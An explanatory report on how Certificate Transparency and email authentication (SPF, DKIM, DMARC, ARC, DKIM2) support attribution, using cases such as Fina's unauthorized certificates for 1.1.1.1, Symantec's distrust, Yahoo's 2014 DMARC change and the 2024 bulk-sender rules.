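Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use it to look up website addresses, so an impostor could see which sites people visit and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour and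 four more after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still valid in September 2025, and one of those had been valid since May.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, which could quickly show who was responsible once somebody checked them. But the first public report came only on 1 September 2025, on the technology forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then mishandled two reports sent to its vulnerability programme. On 3 September, its staff saw a third report on a mailing list and declared an incident. Fifteen minutes later, they had a list of nine certificates.

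Cloudflare gives three reasons why its monitoring failed. Its system did not send alerts for certificates that cover IP addresses. It also filtered alerts so poorly that staff could not review them all by hand. Because of this noise, Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its domains.

Microsoft's list of trusted authorities and a European Union list both included Fina, but the lists used by Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. An attacker would also have needed a certificate's private key and a way to intercept traffic. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, though it admits that it could not have seen some kinds of interception. It also considers the discovery lucky. Most DNS software doesn't check for SCTs, so the certificates would have worked there even if Fina had never logged them.

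Microsoft began blocking the known certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last ones the next morning. Perincic reported on Fina's behalf, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, that staff had created the certificates for internal tests and entered the address by mistake. The report lists thirteen certificates, because outsiders had also found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina had sampled only customers' certificates in its internal checks, and it had no software to check certificates for errors before issuing them. At the Croatian regulator's request, Fina hired a new auditor, who finished in February 2026. The discussion of the incident continued into March and mentions no decision by Microsoft to stop trusting Fina.

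### The same mistake at Symantec

Symantec had also issued test certificates for other people's domains, with much more serious consequences for the company. In September 2015 Google found a Symantec precertificate for google.com in the logs. It was for an extended-validation certificate, so Chrome's first logging rule already covered it. Google knew it had not requested the certificate, and it controlled a browser that Symantec's customers depended on. The discovery led Google to impose a stricter logging rule on Symantec in 2016.

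In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, found additional improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google and Mozilla then decided to phase out trust in Symantec's existing certificate business, and Chrome completed the removal in late 2018. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites Symantec as a case in which the logs exposed an authority. The logs supplied similar evidence against Fina, but the browser makers with the strictest rules did not trust Fina, so they had no trust to withdraw.

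### How many certificates do monitors miss?

Few site owners can read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that from June 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. Most owners rely on third-party monitors, which copy the logs and let people search them by domain name or sign up for alerts.

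Li and colleagues tested five monitors in October 2018 by searching for certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. They had no complete list of these certificates, so they compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. The best monitor missed 12.6% of them and the worst missed 52.3%. For 5,000 less popular sites, tested in January 2019, the share missed ranged from 0.1% to 22.2%, depending on the monitor and the sites' popularity. Some monitors had backlogs, and crt.sh had left a few entries unprocessed for more than a year. Google's monitor often omitted certificates that the logs held only as precertificates.

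In a smaller test, the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew which certificates the monitors should return. Four monitors returned all of them within eight hours, but Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

Ayer disputes the larger test, in which the monitor run by his company, SSLMate, appeared to miss 47.1% of the popular sites' certificates. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion that Kimura (2023) started, he objected that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He also said that they had counted certificates browsers would reject, and that they could not name any browser-valid certificate his monitor lacked. Ayer has a commercial interest, but the errors he describes are specific and would inflate SSLMate's figure. They don't explain the other monitors' results.

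A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes certificates that a monitor returned late from those it never found. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, queried six monitors daily about nearly 4,000 domains for 52 days in early 2020. The table gives shares of the 964,050 different certificates in their data.

| Monitor | Missing from results at least once | Never returned during the trial |
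|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

SSLMate's monitor eventually returned every certificate, which supports Ayer's defence. Most of its misses came from searches that failed with an error message, so a user would have known something was wrong. Entrust's figure is high mainly because the company capped each search at 5,000 certificates, a limit that affected only 22 very large domains.

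Entrust's search was also case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and someone searching Entrust for "www.facebook.com" would not have found it. Sun and colleagues found 1,428 certificates with mixed-case names in their data, and Entrust's search missed all of them.

These percentages are now old, and Google has suspended its monitor. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that Censys added most new certificates soon after the logs published them. But Sun and colleagues knew of no mechanism that routinely checks monitors, so site owners have little way of knowing how good a monitor is today. A perfect search service would not have helped Cloudflare, because its staff found the certificates easily once they searched.

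### A log with two versions

A monitor can report only certificates in the version of the log it receives. Suppose a log operator helps a certificate authority attack one person with a false certificate. In this attack, called a split view, the operator shows the victim a version of the log that contains the certificate and shows monitors a version that doesn't. Each version only ever grows, so every reader's consistency proofs succeed. The operator has signed two conflicting roots, which would prove the cheating only if somebody obtained both. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) observes that tree proofs have limited value when everybody sees a different version of the log.

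The operator could also issue an SCT and never add the certificate to any version of the log. Anyone who has the SCT can expose this by requesting an inclusion proof, which the operator cannot provide. Monitors cannot do so because they never see the SCT.

In one proposed defence, called gossip, readers exchange the signed roots they have received and look for conflicts. In another, called SCT auditing, browsers send SCTs to an independent party that checks whether the certificates are in the logs. Treitz tested both with Tamarin, software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Without either defence, Certificate Transparency could reliably identify the guilty parties only if the log was honest. SCT auditing removed the need for an honest log, but gossip did not. Gossip misses a certificate that the operator leaves out of every version of the log, because the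 omission creates no conflict for readers to find.

Among the major browsers, Treitz found SCT auditing only in Chrome, which sends Google a random selection of SCTs from users who have opted in. This sample could easily miss an attack on a handful of people. Firefox and Safari do no SCT auditing, and Treitz found no information about Edge or Brave. No major browser requests inclusion proofs itself, partly because each request would reveal to the log operator which site the user was visiting.

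There is some evidence that log operators have behaved honestly. In 2018, a monitor called Edgecombe compared signed roots from most public logs with those seen by three other sources, and Li and colleagues found no split views in its published results. Chrome's two-operator rule also makes a split view harder to arrange.

### Few operators and growing costs

Chrome and Firefox each rely on seven log operators, and Safari on eight, by Treitz's count. Operators must store every certificate they accept and serve it to anyone who asks. In October 2018, the 88 logs that Li and colleagues examined held 2.87 billion records, or nearly 16 terabytes. Sun and colleagues cite figures of about 6 million new records a day that year and about 15 million a day in 2022. The original design stores the records in a database that must answer each reader's queries, and Encryption Consulting, a security company,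 says it struggles at this scale. The newer Static CT API costs less to run because it publishes the log as ordinary files that are easy to copy.

Of the 88 logs in 2018, 19 had shut down and another 13 were running with errors. Google's logs received about 65% of the new records in the second half of that year. Browser makers can supervise a small number of operators more easily, but each failure then affects more certificates, and an attacker needs to corrupt fewer organisations.

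Even planned changes cause problems. Operators divide their logs by certificate expiry date, and authorities have to start using new logs twice a year. Some authorities adopted new logs too early, which caused certificates to fail on Apple devices. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) counts 16 authorities that mishandled a switch to new logs or to the new design in one week of December 2025.

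### Publishing internal names

A certificate lists the names of the machines it covers, so logging it can show outsiders how a company's network is organised. In the Fina case, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three of the certificates for 1.1.1.1 on a Mozilla mailing list. The next day, another participant searched for more of Fina's mistakes and found certificates for private network addresses and for machines called "finadok" and "spoint2013". Authorities are not supposed to put such names in public certificates, but many legitimate names are also revealing, such as that of a server for an unannounced product.

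Hiding names makes monitoring harder. Some authorities logged certificates with a question mark in place of part of each name, the option that had caused trouble for Symantec's customers in Chrome. Sun and colleagues examined 42,269 of these certificates. If every name in a certificate was partly hidden, neither Google's nor Facebook's monitor could find it, so a site owner might never have learned of it. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, keeps the names of individual machines out of the log but still lets the owner see the domain.

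### Four conditions for a useful log

A log can support attribution only if its entries are complete, someone has a reason to read them, that reader can recognise a bad entry, and someone can impose a sanction.

Certificate logs are still not quite complete. In late 2025, the certificate authority Fina had 33 valid certificates for payment services that it had not logged. Chrome's new logging rule covers only authorities that Chrome trusts, and Chrome did not trust Fina. Microsoft did, but according to a participant in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), Microsoft had changed a planned logging requirement before it took effect.

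Site owners have the most reason to look for false certificates, but they often leave reading the logs to someone with less at stake. In the discussion that Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that customers should get a monitor's promise of complete results in a contract. Without one, they have no grounds for complaint if the monitor misses something. The people who first reported Fina's certificates had no contract with Cloudflare.

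A site owner who keeps a list of genuine certificates can fairly easily recognise a false one. The monitor in Dahlberg's *silentct* (2025) works this way, alerting owners only to certificates that their own systems did not request. Outsiders can check CAA records, in which a domain owner states which authorities may issue its certificates. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) compares these records with newly logged certificates. This method covers only domain names, so it would not have flagged a certificate for an IP address such as 1.1.1.1. Readers of an AI agent's action log may find it harder to recognise unauthorised actions unless they also have a record of what the principal authorised.

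It is mainly the companies that decide which authorities their software trusts that can punish an authority. Chrome and Mozilla did this to Entrust when they stopped trusting certificates it issued after November 2024. Logs can help enforce such a cut-off date. When Mozilla set one for GLOBALTRUST, Ben Wilson of Mozilla wrote in *Distrust dates for GLOBALTRUST 2020 CA* (2024) that Mozilla would watch for reports of certificates whose stated start dates did not match their SCTs, a possible sign of backdating. Microsoft has been slower to adopt such measures. In *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*, Goodley (2026) proposed that authorities disclose all incidents publicly from April 2026, and listed a Microsoft-approved set of logs as a future addition. Cloudflare had the evidence against Fina but could only ask Fina to revoke the certificates and Microsoft to block them.

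## How email authentication works and where forwarding breaks it

Email began without a check on the sender's address comparable to a browser's check of a site's certificate. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982 and still carries mail between servers, lets a sending server put any address in the From line. A criminal could write to a hotel's guests from what looked like the hotel's own address and ask for their card details.

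Three later standards address this problem. SPF compares the sending server's internet address with a list the domain's owner publishes. DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC ties both results to the From line the reader sees. They work well when a message goes straight from sender to recipient, but much less well when an intermediary such as a forwarding service or mailing list passes it on.

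### One message, three checks

Suppose Ana, who works at the hotel in Lisbon, sends an email with the subject "Spring meeting" from ana@hotel.example to Ben, whose mailbox is at inbox.example. The message has two sender addresses. Ana's server gives the first, called the envelope sender or MAIL FROM, before it transmits the message. Undeliverable mail goes back to this address, which Ben normally never sees. The second is in the message's From line, which Ben's mail program displays. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) note in *Forward Pass* that the two addresses can differ for honest or fraudulent reasons.

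The hotel has published three text records in the domain name system:

```
hotel.example                "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:spf.mailhost.example -all"
s1._domainkey.hotel.example  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
_dmarc.hotel.example         "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@hotel.example"
```

The first record is for SPF, the Sender Policy Framework. Ben's server looks up this record using the domain in the envelope sender, then checks whether the record permits the connecting server's address. The "ip4" term permits one address, and the "include" term permits every server listed by mailhost.example, a company that sends the hotel's newsletters. The "-all" at the end means any other server fails. Ana's message comes from 192.0.2.10, so it passes regardless of the address in its From line.

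The second record holds a public key for DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The hotel's server signed the body of Ana's message and some of its header lines, including the subject, and attached the signature with the label "d=hotel.example". Ben's server fetches the key and uses it to confirm that the signature is valid.

Even together, these two checks don't protect Ben from a forged From line. A criminal who owns another domain can publish valid records for it and pass both checks under that name, while the From line still shows Ana's address. DMARC, or Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, therefore requires alignment, a match between the domain in the From line and a domain that SPF or DKIM has verified:

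DMARC passes if (SPF passes and its domain aligns) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns)

Relaxed alignment, the default, only requires the two domains to share an organisational domain, so news.hotel.example aligns with hotel.example. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Ana's message passes under both settings.

The hotel uses the "p" tag in the third record to tell receivers how it would like them to treat mail that fails. A value of "none" expresses no preference. "Quarantine" means the domain owner considers such mail suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder. "Reject" means the owner considers a failure clear evidence of misuse and wants receivers to refuse the message. Receivers may decide otherwise. The "rua" tag gives an address for summary reports, which show the owner which servers are sending mail in its name. *Domain-Based Message Authentication,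 Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the revised text of the standard, advises owners to use these reports to find and fix their own unauthenticated mail before they ask receivers to quarantine or reject failures.

### The same message by way of a forwarder and a mailing list

Ben also has an old university address, ben@alumni.example, which forwards everything to his mailbox. If Ana writes to that address, Ben's server receives her message from the university's server, which is not on the hotel's SPF list, so SPF fails. The university has not changed the content, so the DKIM signature is still valid and DMARC passes.

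Some forwarders replace the envelope sender with their own address. SPF then passes for alumni.example, but that domain doesn't align with Ana's From line, so DMARC again depends on the DKIM signature. If the hotel had set up SPF without DKIM, its forwarded mail would fail DMARC whether or not the forwarder replaced the envelope sender. Liu and colleagues tested 16 mail providers and found that seven kept the original envelope sender and seven replaced it. The other two, Outlook and Freemail, copied the From address into the envelope, which also tends to break SPF.

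A mailing list causes more problems. Suppose Ana posts her message to a hoteliers' list at lists.example, and Ben is a member. The list software changes the subject to "[Hoteliers] Spring meeting" and sends out copies with its own envelope sender to collect reports of failed deliveries. SPF passes for lists.example instead of the hotel's domain, and DKIM fails because the software changed the subject the hotel had signed.

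| Route to Ben | SPF | Hotel's DKIM signature | DMARC for hotel.example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Passes for hotel.example | Passes | Passes |
| Forwarder that keeps the envelope sender | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Forwarder that replaces the envelope sender | Passes for alumni.example | Passes | Passes |
| Mailing list that edits the subject | Passes for lists.example | Fails | Fails |

A DMARC failure is therefore weak evidence of forgery when the message may have come through a mailing list. The hotel cannot solve the problem by adding forwarders to its SPF record, because its correspondents choose the forwarders. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) calls it infeasible for senders to cover every possible forwarder.

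The hotel's "-all" adds another risk because some servers reject a message as soon as SPF fails, before receiving the content or the DKIM signature. Such a server could reject Ana's forwarded message even though it would have passed DMARC. The hotel's reports would not show the rejection, because the server never received the From line containing the domain.

### Yahoo and AOL in April 2014

DMARC suited companies that send receipts and notices straight to customers, but Yahoo applied it to millions of people who used their addresses for everything. In the spring of 2014, criminals who had secretly collected data on who knew whom were sending phishing messages that appeared to come from recipients' acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. In early April, Yahoo published a reject policy for yahoo.com. *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015), an article from the industry group behind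 DMARC, quotes a Yahoo executive who wrote that the phishing attempts were "nearly stopped in their tracks". The claim comes without figures, but it is plausible because receivers could now refuse any forged message that used the exact domain.

They also refused real messages that Yahoo users had posted to mailing lists. Within days, CircleID's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) explained that most list mail fails DMARC through no fault of the list. In *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, posted on a forum for network operators, Simes (2014) confirmed a surge of returned mail across the lists he ran and put every Yahoo address on them under moderation. Three days later, Fidelman (2014) wrote in *responding to DMARC breakage* that Yahoo and several other very large mail systems were "bouncing huge amounts of mail".

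Mailing list subscribers who had never used Yahoo could also lose their subscriptions. If a Gmail user's server rejected list messages that other people had posted from Yahoo, the list software might treat the rejections as a sign that the Gmail address had stopped working. After enough rejections, it would remove the address.

AOL, in a similar situation, moved to reject on 22 April, according to the discussion in *AOL Mail updates DMARC policy to 'reject'* (Sheldon, 2014). In *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, Grooten (2014) suspected that Yahoo had too few users on mailing lists to care about them when its domain was under heavy abuse. If so, the decision made sense for Yahoo, which had to change only one DNS record to protect its users. List operators did most of the repair work. Yahoo's change covered all its users' mail at once, whereas Google applied Chrome's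 logging rule to a small group first.

List software now avoids the failure by rewriting the From line. Ana's post might arrive from the list's own address, or from a constructed one such as ana=hotel.example@user.lists.example. DMARC passes because the domain in the From line is now the list's. But this result gives Ben's server no evidence about Ana's domain, so the server has to rely on the list to identify the author. If the list failed to check incoming mail properly, a forged post would reach Ben with the same DMARC pass.

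The revised standard, which replaced the 2015 version in May 2026, calls for more care from domain owners and receivers. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a reject policy, and domains that do publish one must not rely on SPF alone. Receivers must not reject a message solely because of a reject policy. If they know nothing else about the message, they must treat it as if the policy were quarantine. Herr and Levine doubt that this will change much. They observe that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect it.

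### ARC and the intermediary's word

The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, lets an intermediary vouch for the authentication results it saw before it altered a message. The IETF published it as an experimental protocol in 2019. Each participating intermediary adds three header fields. One records the results of its authentication checks on the incoming message, another contains a signature for the outgoing message, and a third seals the chain of earlier ARC entries.

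In Ana's case, the list would record that SPF, DKIM and DMARC had all passed for hotel.example when her message arrived. Ben's server would find that DMARC now fails and check the list's ARC signature. It could then accept the message based on the results the list recorded.

A dishonest list could attach the same statement to a message that Ana never wrote, and the list's signature would be just as valid. Ben's server therefore needs an independent reason to trust lists.example. An ARC entry also does not record what the intermediary changed, so adding a subject tag would leave the same kind of entry as replacing a bank account number.

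Adams and Levine report that ARC worked early on inside single organisations, but these needed it least because their servers already trusted one another. Across the internet, receivers would have needed a reputation system covering thousands of changing intermediaries, and nobody managed to build one. Some receivers kept lists of approved intermediaries instead, which helped only the intermediaries on them. Such lists also give attackers a reason to break into an approved intermediary or imitate one.

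In April 2026 Adams and Levine proposed that the IETF reclassify ARC as "Historic" and discourage its further use between unrelated organisations. On 14 November the chair of the working group, Barry Leiba, suggested dropping the proposal until a successor was finished, and invited comments until the end of the month. Suped, which sells DMARC monitoring, reported in *ARC is being retired* (2026) that ARC was still experimental on 22 November. Another vendor's page, CaptainDNS's *Is ARC dead*, stresses that the proposal concerns the standard's status, not any provider switching ARC off.

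### DKIM2

The intended successor is a new version of DKIM. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that every system that forwards a message add a signature, and that any system that changes the message attach a "recipe" for undoing the change. The hoteliers' list would attach a recipe for restoring the subject to "Spring meeting". Ben's server could follow it to recover the message as Ana sent it, then check the hotel's original signature. The server could also identify exactly what the list had added.

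Each DKIM2 signature would also cover the envelope's sender and recipient addresses, to guard against replay, in which somebody sends copies of a signed message to thousands of other people. The signature remains valid on those copies today because DKIM covers the content but not the delivery address. Under DKIM2, a copy sent to an unexpected address would not match the signed record of its route.

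Receivers would still have to decide whether to trust the intermediaries that changed a message, but they could base that decision on the changes themselves. DKIM2 is unfinished. The draft of 1 November 2026 was its tenth version as a working-group document. In September, the IETF's *DKIM2-BCP* (2026), a draft guide to using DKIM2, still listed its relationship to DMARC as an open question. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) found no support for DKIM2 at the major mailbox providers as of August.

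### Receivers that accepted failing mail

A reject policy protects a domain only if receivers follow it, and legitimate forwarding gives them good reason to make exceptions. Liu and colleagues measured the extent of these exceptions. They opened forwarding accounts at the 16 mail providers and four mailing-list services, and receiving accounts at the same 16 providers. They sent genuine and forged messages through every combination of forwarder and receiver. The From lines used three domains that the researchers owned, which differed only in their DMARC policy. For each message, they recorded whether the receiver delivered it to the inbox, put it in the spam folder or rejected it, and whether the reader saw a warning.

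Five providers, including Outlook and Fastmail, put failing mail in the spam folder when the domain's policy was reject. This departed from the standard at the time but closely resembles the default in the 2026 revision. The spam folder is a weaker safeguard than rejection because users can open the message or tell the provider to trust the domain. All 16 providers let users override DMARC results in some form, although several did not allow this for domains with a reject policy.

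Three providers relaxed their checks for mail from well-known forwarders:

- Gmail delivered messages forwarded by Gmail or Outlook that failed both SPF and DMARC, unless the domain's policy was reject.
- Outlook normally quarantined failing mail even from domains with a policy of none, but accepted it when it came through any of nine major providers.
- Mail.ru accepted failing messages forwarded by Gmail, again unless the policy was reject.

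These receivers were in effect relying on another company to have already stopped forgeries. The forwarder has little reason to be strict, because the harm falls on people who use other services. Liu and colleagues showed that attackers could combine such gaps to get forged mail into inboxes, where it appeared to come from any of tens of thousands of popular domains, including those of several US government departments. They reported the problems to the providers, so some services may behave differently now. The 16 providers exclude Chinese services and others that the researchers could not use for their tests.

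### One SPF record for thousands of customers

SPF's designers assumed that each organisation would run its own mail servers, but most now rent them. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports that 22.4% of popular domains that receive mail ran their own incoming server in July 2026, down from 44.6% in 2016. Google and Microsoft together received the mail for 38.6%. When a domain owner authorises a large provider to send its mail, the SPF record usually covers servers that the provider's other customers use too.

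Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025) measured how broad these permissions are in *Lazy Gatekeepers*. They collected the SPF records of 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and followed each "include" to count the addresses it authorised. About a third of the domains with SPF records authorised fewer than 20 addresses, but 34.7% authorised more than 100,000. Nearly all of the second group (2,507,097 domains) did so by including somebody else's record, most often a large provider's. Only 9,994 listed such large ranges themselves. Thirty-nine domains explicitly authorised every IPv4 address (the older and still most common kind), which makes the SPF check meaningless.

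An SPF pass for one of these domains shows only that the message came from a very large pool of servers. The provider determines whether another customer can use the domain's name. All 16 providers that Liu and colleagues tested shared servers among customers, and they restricted what each customer could put in the From line to prevent customers from using one another's domains. Where a provider enforces this restriction well, the number of authorised addresses overstates the danger, although forwarding can still undermine the restriction. Czybik and colleagues nevertheless showed in a case study that broad records make forgery easier.

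The settings that providers recommend can spread mistakes as easily as permissions. The standard allows an SPF record to require at most ten DNS lookups, but the hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14. Czybik and colleagues traced faulty records on 68,347 domains to that advice. Customers who copied such settings could end up with broken protection without knowing it, just as Cloudflare's customers had gained Certificate Transparency without knowing it.

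The DMARC working group considered dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree. The revised standard instead suggests that domain owners mark overly broad sources with a question mark in the SPF record, so that mail from those sources cannot pass DMARC through SPF.

### What a pass shows about the sender

When Ana's message passes DMARC on Ben's server, the result shows that hotel.example authorised the use of its domain, but not that Ana wrote the message. Herr and Levine point out that the checks do not validate the part of an address before the @ sign. A colleague might be able to send mail in Ana's name through the hotel's server, and a thief with her password certainly could. Only the hotel's records might show which of them did it. An investigator faces much the same problem when an AI agent's operator signs for many instances with one key.

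DMARC also covers only the exact domain. A criminal can write "Lisbon Hotel Reservations" as the display name in front of an unrelated address, or register a domain that looks like the hotel's. Such messages can pass every check, because the criminal controls the domain in the From line. Many mail programs show the display name more prominently than the address, so Ben may not notice that the address is wrong.

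A pass also doesn't mean that Ben wants the message. Any domain owner, including a spammer, can publish an SPF record, sign with DKIM and align both with the From line. As more honest senders authenticated their mail, spammers gained a reason to do the same, and large mailbox providers later strengthened that reason by introducing rules for bulk senders. Spammers can do this easily because a new domain is cheap and the records are the same ones that honest senders use.

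A pass still helps receivers because it gives them a domain whose past behaviour they can judge. If hotel.example has sent wanted mail for years, that record can help a new message that passes, and forgeries that fail should not damage it. New domains have no such record, and Liu and colleagues found that some services, including Gmail and Outlook, sent their mail to the spam folder until users had interacted with it enough. So before their tests, the researchers had to exchange authenticated messages with their own accounts and mark those that landed in spam as wanted.

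Established domains are worth abusing because of their reputation. A spammer who takes over a real customer's account can send mail that passes authentication under a respected company's domain. A spammer can also replay a single signed message many times, since every copy carries the original domain's valid signature. In both cases the receiver correctly identifies the domain, but its owner never meant to send the spam.

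## What happened when mailbox providers required email authentication

DMARC spread slowly while it was voluntary. Czybik and colleagues compiled scans of the million most popular domains. The share with a DMARC record rose from 0.5% in 2014 to about 1% in 2015, 5.1% in 2018, 11.9% in 2022 and 22.6% in May 2023. The last scan used a different list of domains, which may explain part of the final jump. The share with a record for SPF, the older standard, rose from 36.7% to 60.2% over the same nine years.

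Many of the DMARC records did nothing to stop forged mail. According to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 5.4% of popular domains with mail servers had a DMARC record in 2017, but 4.3% had one with a policy of "none", which means the domain owner states no preference about how to handle mail that fails DMARC. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), which covered far more domains, found that 49.68% of DMARC records had this policy.

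Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains why adoption was so low. Nine agreed to take part. The researchers could check eight of their mail services, and seven of these tested incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own domains. One administrator explained that an email provider is "not motivated to set up SPF" but wants everyone who writes to its customers to do so, because a domain's records mainly protect other companies' users. Two said that domains without records generally faced no penalty. Nine volunteers can't represent the whole industry, but their practices were consistent with their answers.

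### Governments order their own agencies to act

Governments could change this for their own domains. On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued *BOD 18-01*, a directive to civilian federal agencies that is now published by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Agencies had 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address for reports, and a year to move to "reject". The directive included domains that send no mail, since criminals can forge those too. Agencies had to file regular progress reports, and the department checked their records with its own scans.

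*The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) reports that DMARC adoption across these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. The starting figure is uncertain because Agari, a vendor of DMARC services quoted in eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, found that 34% of federal agencies had adopted DMARC by November 2017 and 47% by December. Even from the higher figure, the rise was far steeper than any in the voluntary scans.

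Other governments reached high coverage by different methods. In 2018 the Netherlands told central-government bodies to use DMARC or explain publicly why they had not, and Mellafe reports coverage above 95%. Britain combined a requirement with free tools and reports more than 99%. Denmark ordered public bodies in 2023 to set their DMARC policy to reject and is close to full adoption. In Chile, where the government's advice is voluntary, the best available estimate is about 12%, from the DMARC vendor PowerDMARC. These figures count different kinds of domains, and most of the high ones come from the governments themselves. Mellafe is also arguing for a Chilean mandate. The American case is better evidence than this comparison because it follows one group of agencies before and after an order.

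A government knows who runs its domains and can instruct them to finish setting up email authentication. The American directive covered only about 440 domains, by Mellafe's count. Mailbox providers receive mail from millions of domains and have no authority over their owners.

### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set rules for bulk senders

Mailbox providers can, however, refuse mail. Kumaran (2023), a Google product manager, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Google began requiring some form of authentication for messages to Gmail addresses in 2022, and that the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for companies that send mail in bulk on 3 October 2023, and Yahoo made a similar announcement the same day. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, summed up the new policy as "No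 Auth, No Entry".

Microsoft adopted comparable rules in 2025. The table shows the parts that concern authentication.

| Provider and start date | Senders covered | Authentication required | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2024 | Any domain that has ever sent about 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts | SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record of at least p=none, and a From domain that aligns with one of the two checks | Temporary errors, rejection or the spam folder |
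| Yahoo, February 2024 | Bulk senders, with no published number | SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record of at least p=none, and a DMARC pass | Worse delivery, phased in during 2024 |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Domains that send 5,000 or more messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services | SPF and DKIM must both pass, with a DMARC record of at least p=none and a DMARC pass | Rejection |

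The details come from Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*. Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* confirms that Yahoo still had no numeric threshold in July 2026. Google counts a domain and its subdomains together, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting its mail across subdomains. A domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently a bulk sender.

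The providers require both SPF and DKIM, whereas DMARC needs only one of them to pass and align. A sender asked on Microsoft's support forum why Outlook.com had rejected mail that passed both SPF and DMARC, and was told that the mail's DKIM signature had failed.

Google and Yahoo also require senders to make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Authentication makes the complaint limit workable because Google can count complaints against a domain the sender has proved it controls. A bulk sender that exceeds the limit cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

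Google introduced penalties in stages. From February 2024, it returned temporary errors for a small portion of failing mail, with codes that senders could use to identify what to fix. It began rejecting some failing mail in April, according to the timetable quoted in TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. In November 2025, Google warned that it was increasing both temporary errors and permanent rejections. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements stayed the same.

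The penalty for having no DMARC record is less clear. Google's table of penalties lists only the loss of delivery support, but the same page includes an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a record.

Microsoft moved faster. *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* describes its original plan, which was to put failing mail in the junk folder from 5 May 2025 and begin rejecting it at some later date. Puneeth (2025) published the announcement, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, on 2 April and revised it on 29 April, six days before the rules took effect, to say that Microsoft would reject failing messages immediately. Microsoft wanted to avoid confusion about why a message was in the junk folder, according to a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Another Microsoft page, *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*,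 still describes the original plan.

### Billions fewer unauthenticated messages

In autumn 2024 Google reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from a Forbes article. They cannot cover the whole year, because the blog mundo1phone (2024) reprinted them on 8 October. If the 65% and the 265 billion refer to the same period, Gmail received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages instead of about 408 billion.

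The timing and size of the drop suggest that the rules probably had a large effect, but Google's figures don't show how much fraud or spam they prevented. The number of unauthenticated messages would fall if honest companies fixed their settings, if spammers began to authenticate, or if Gmail rejected more mail. Only Google has the data to separate these causes.

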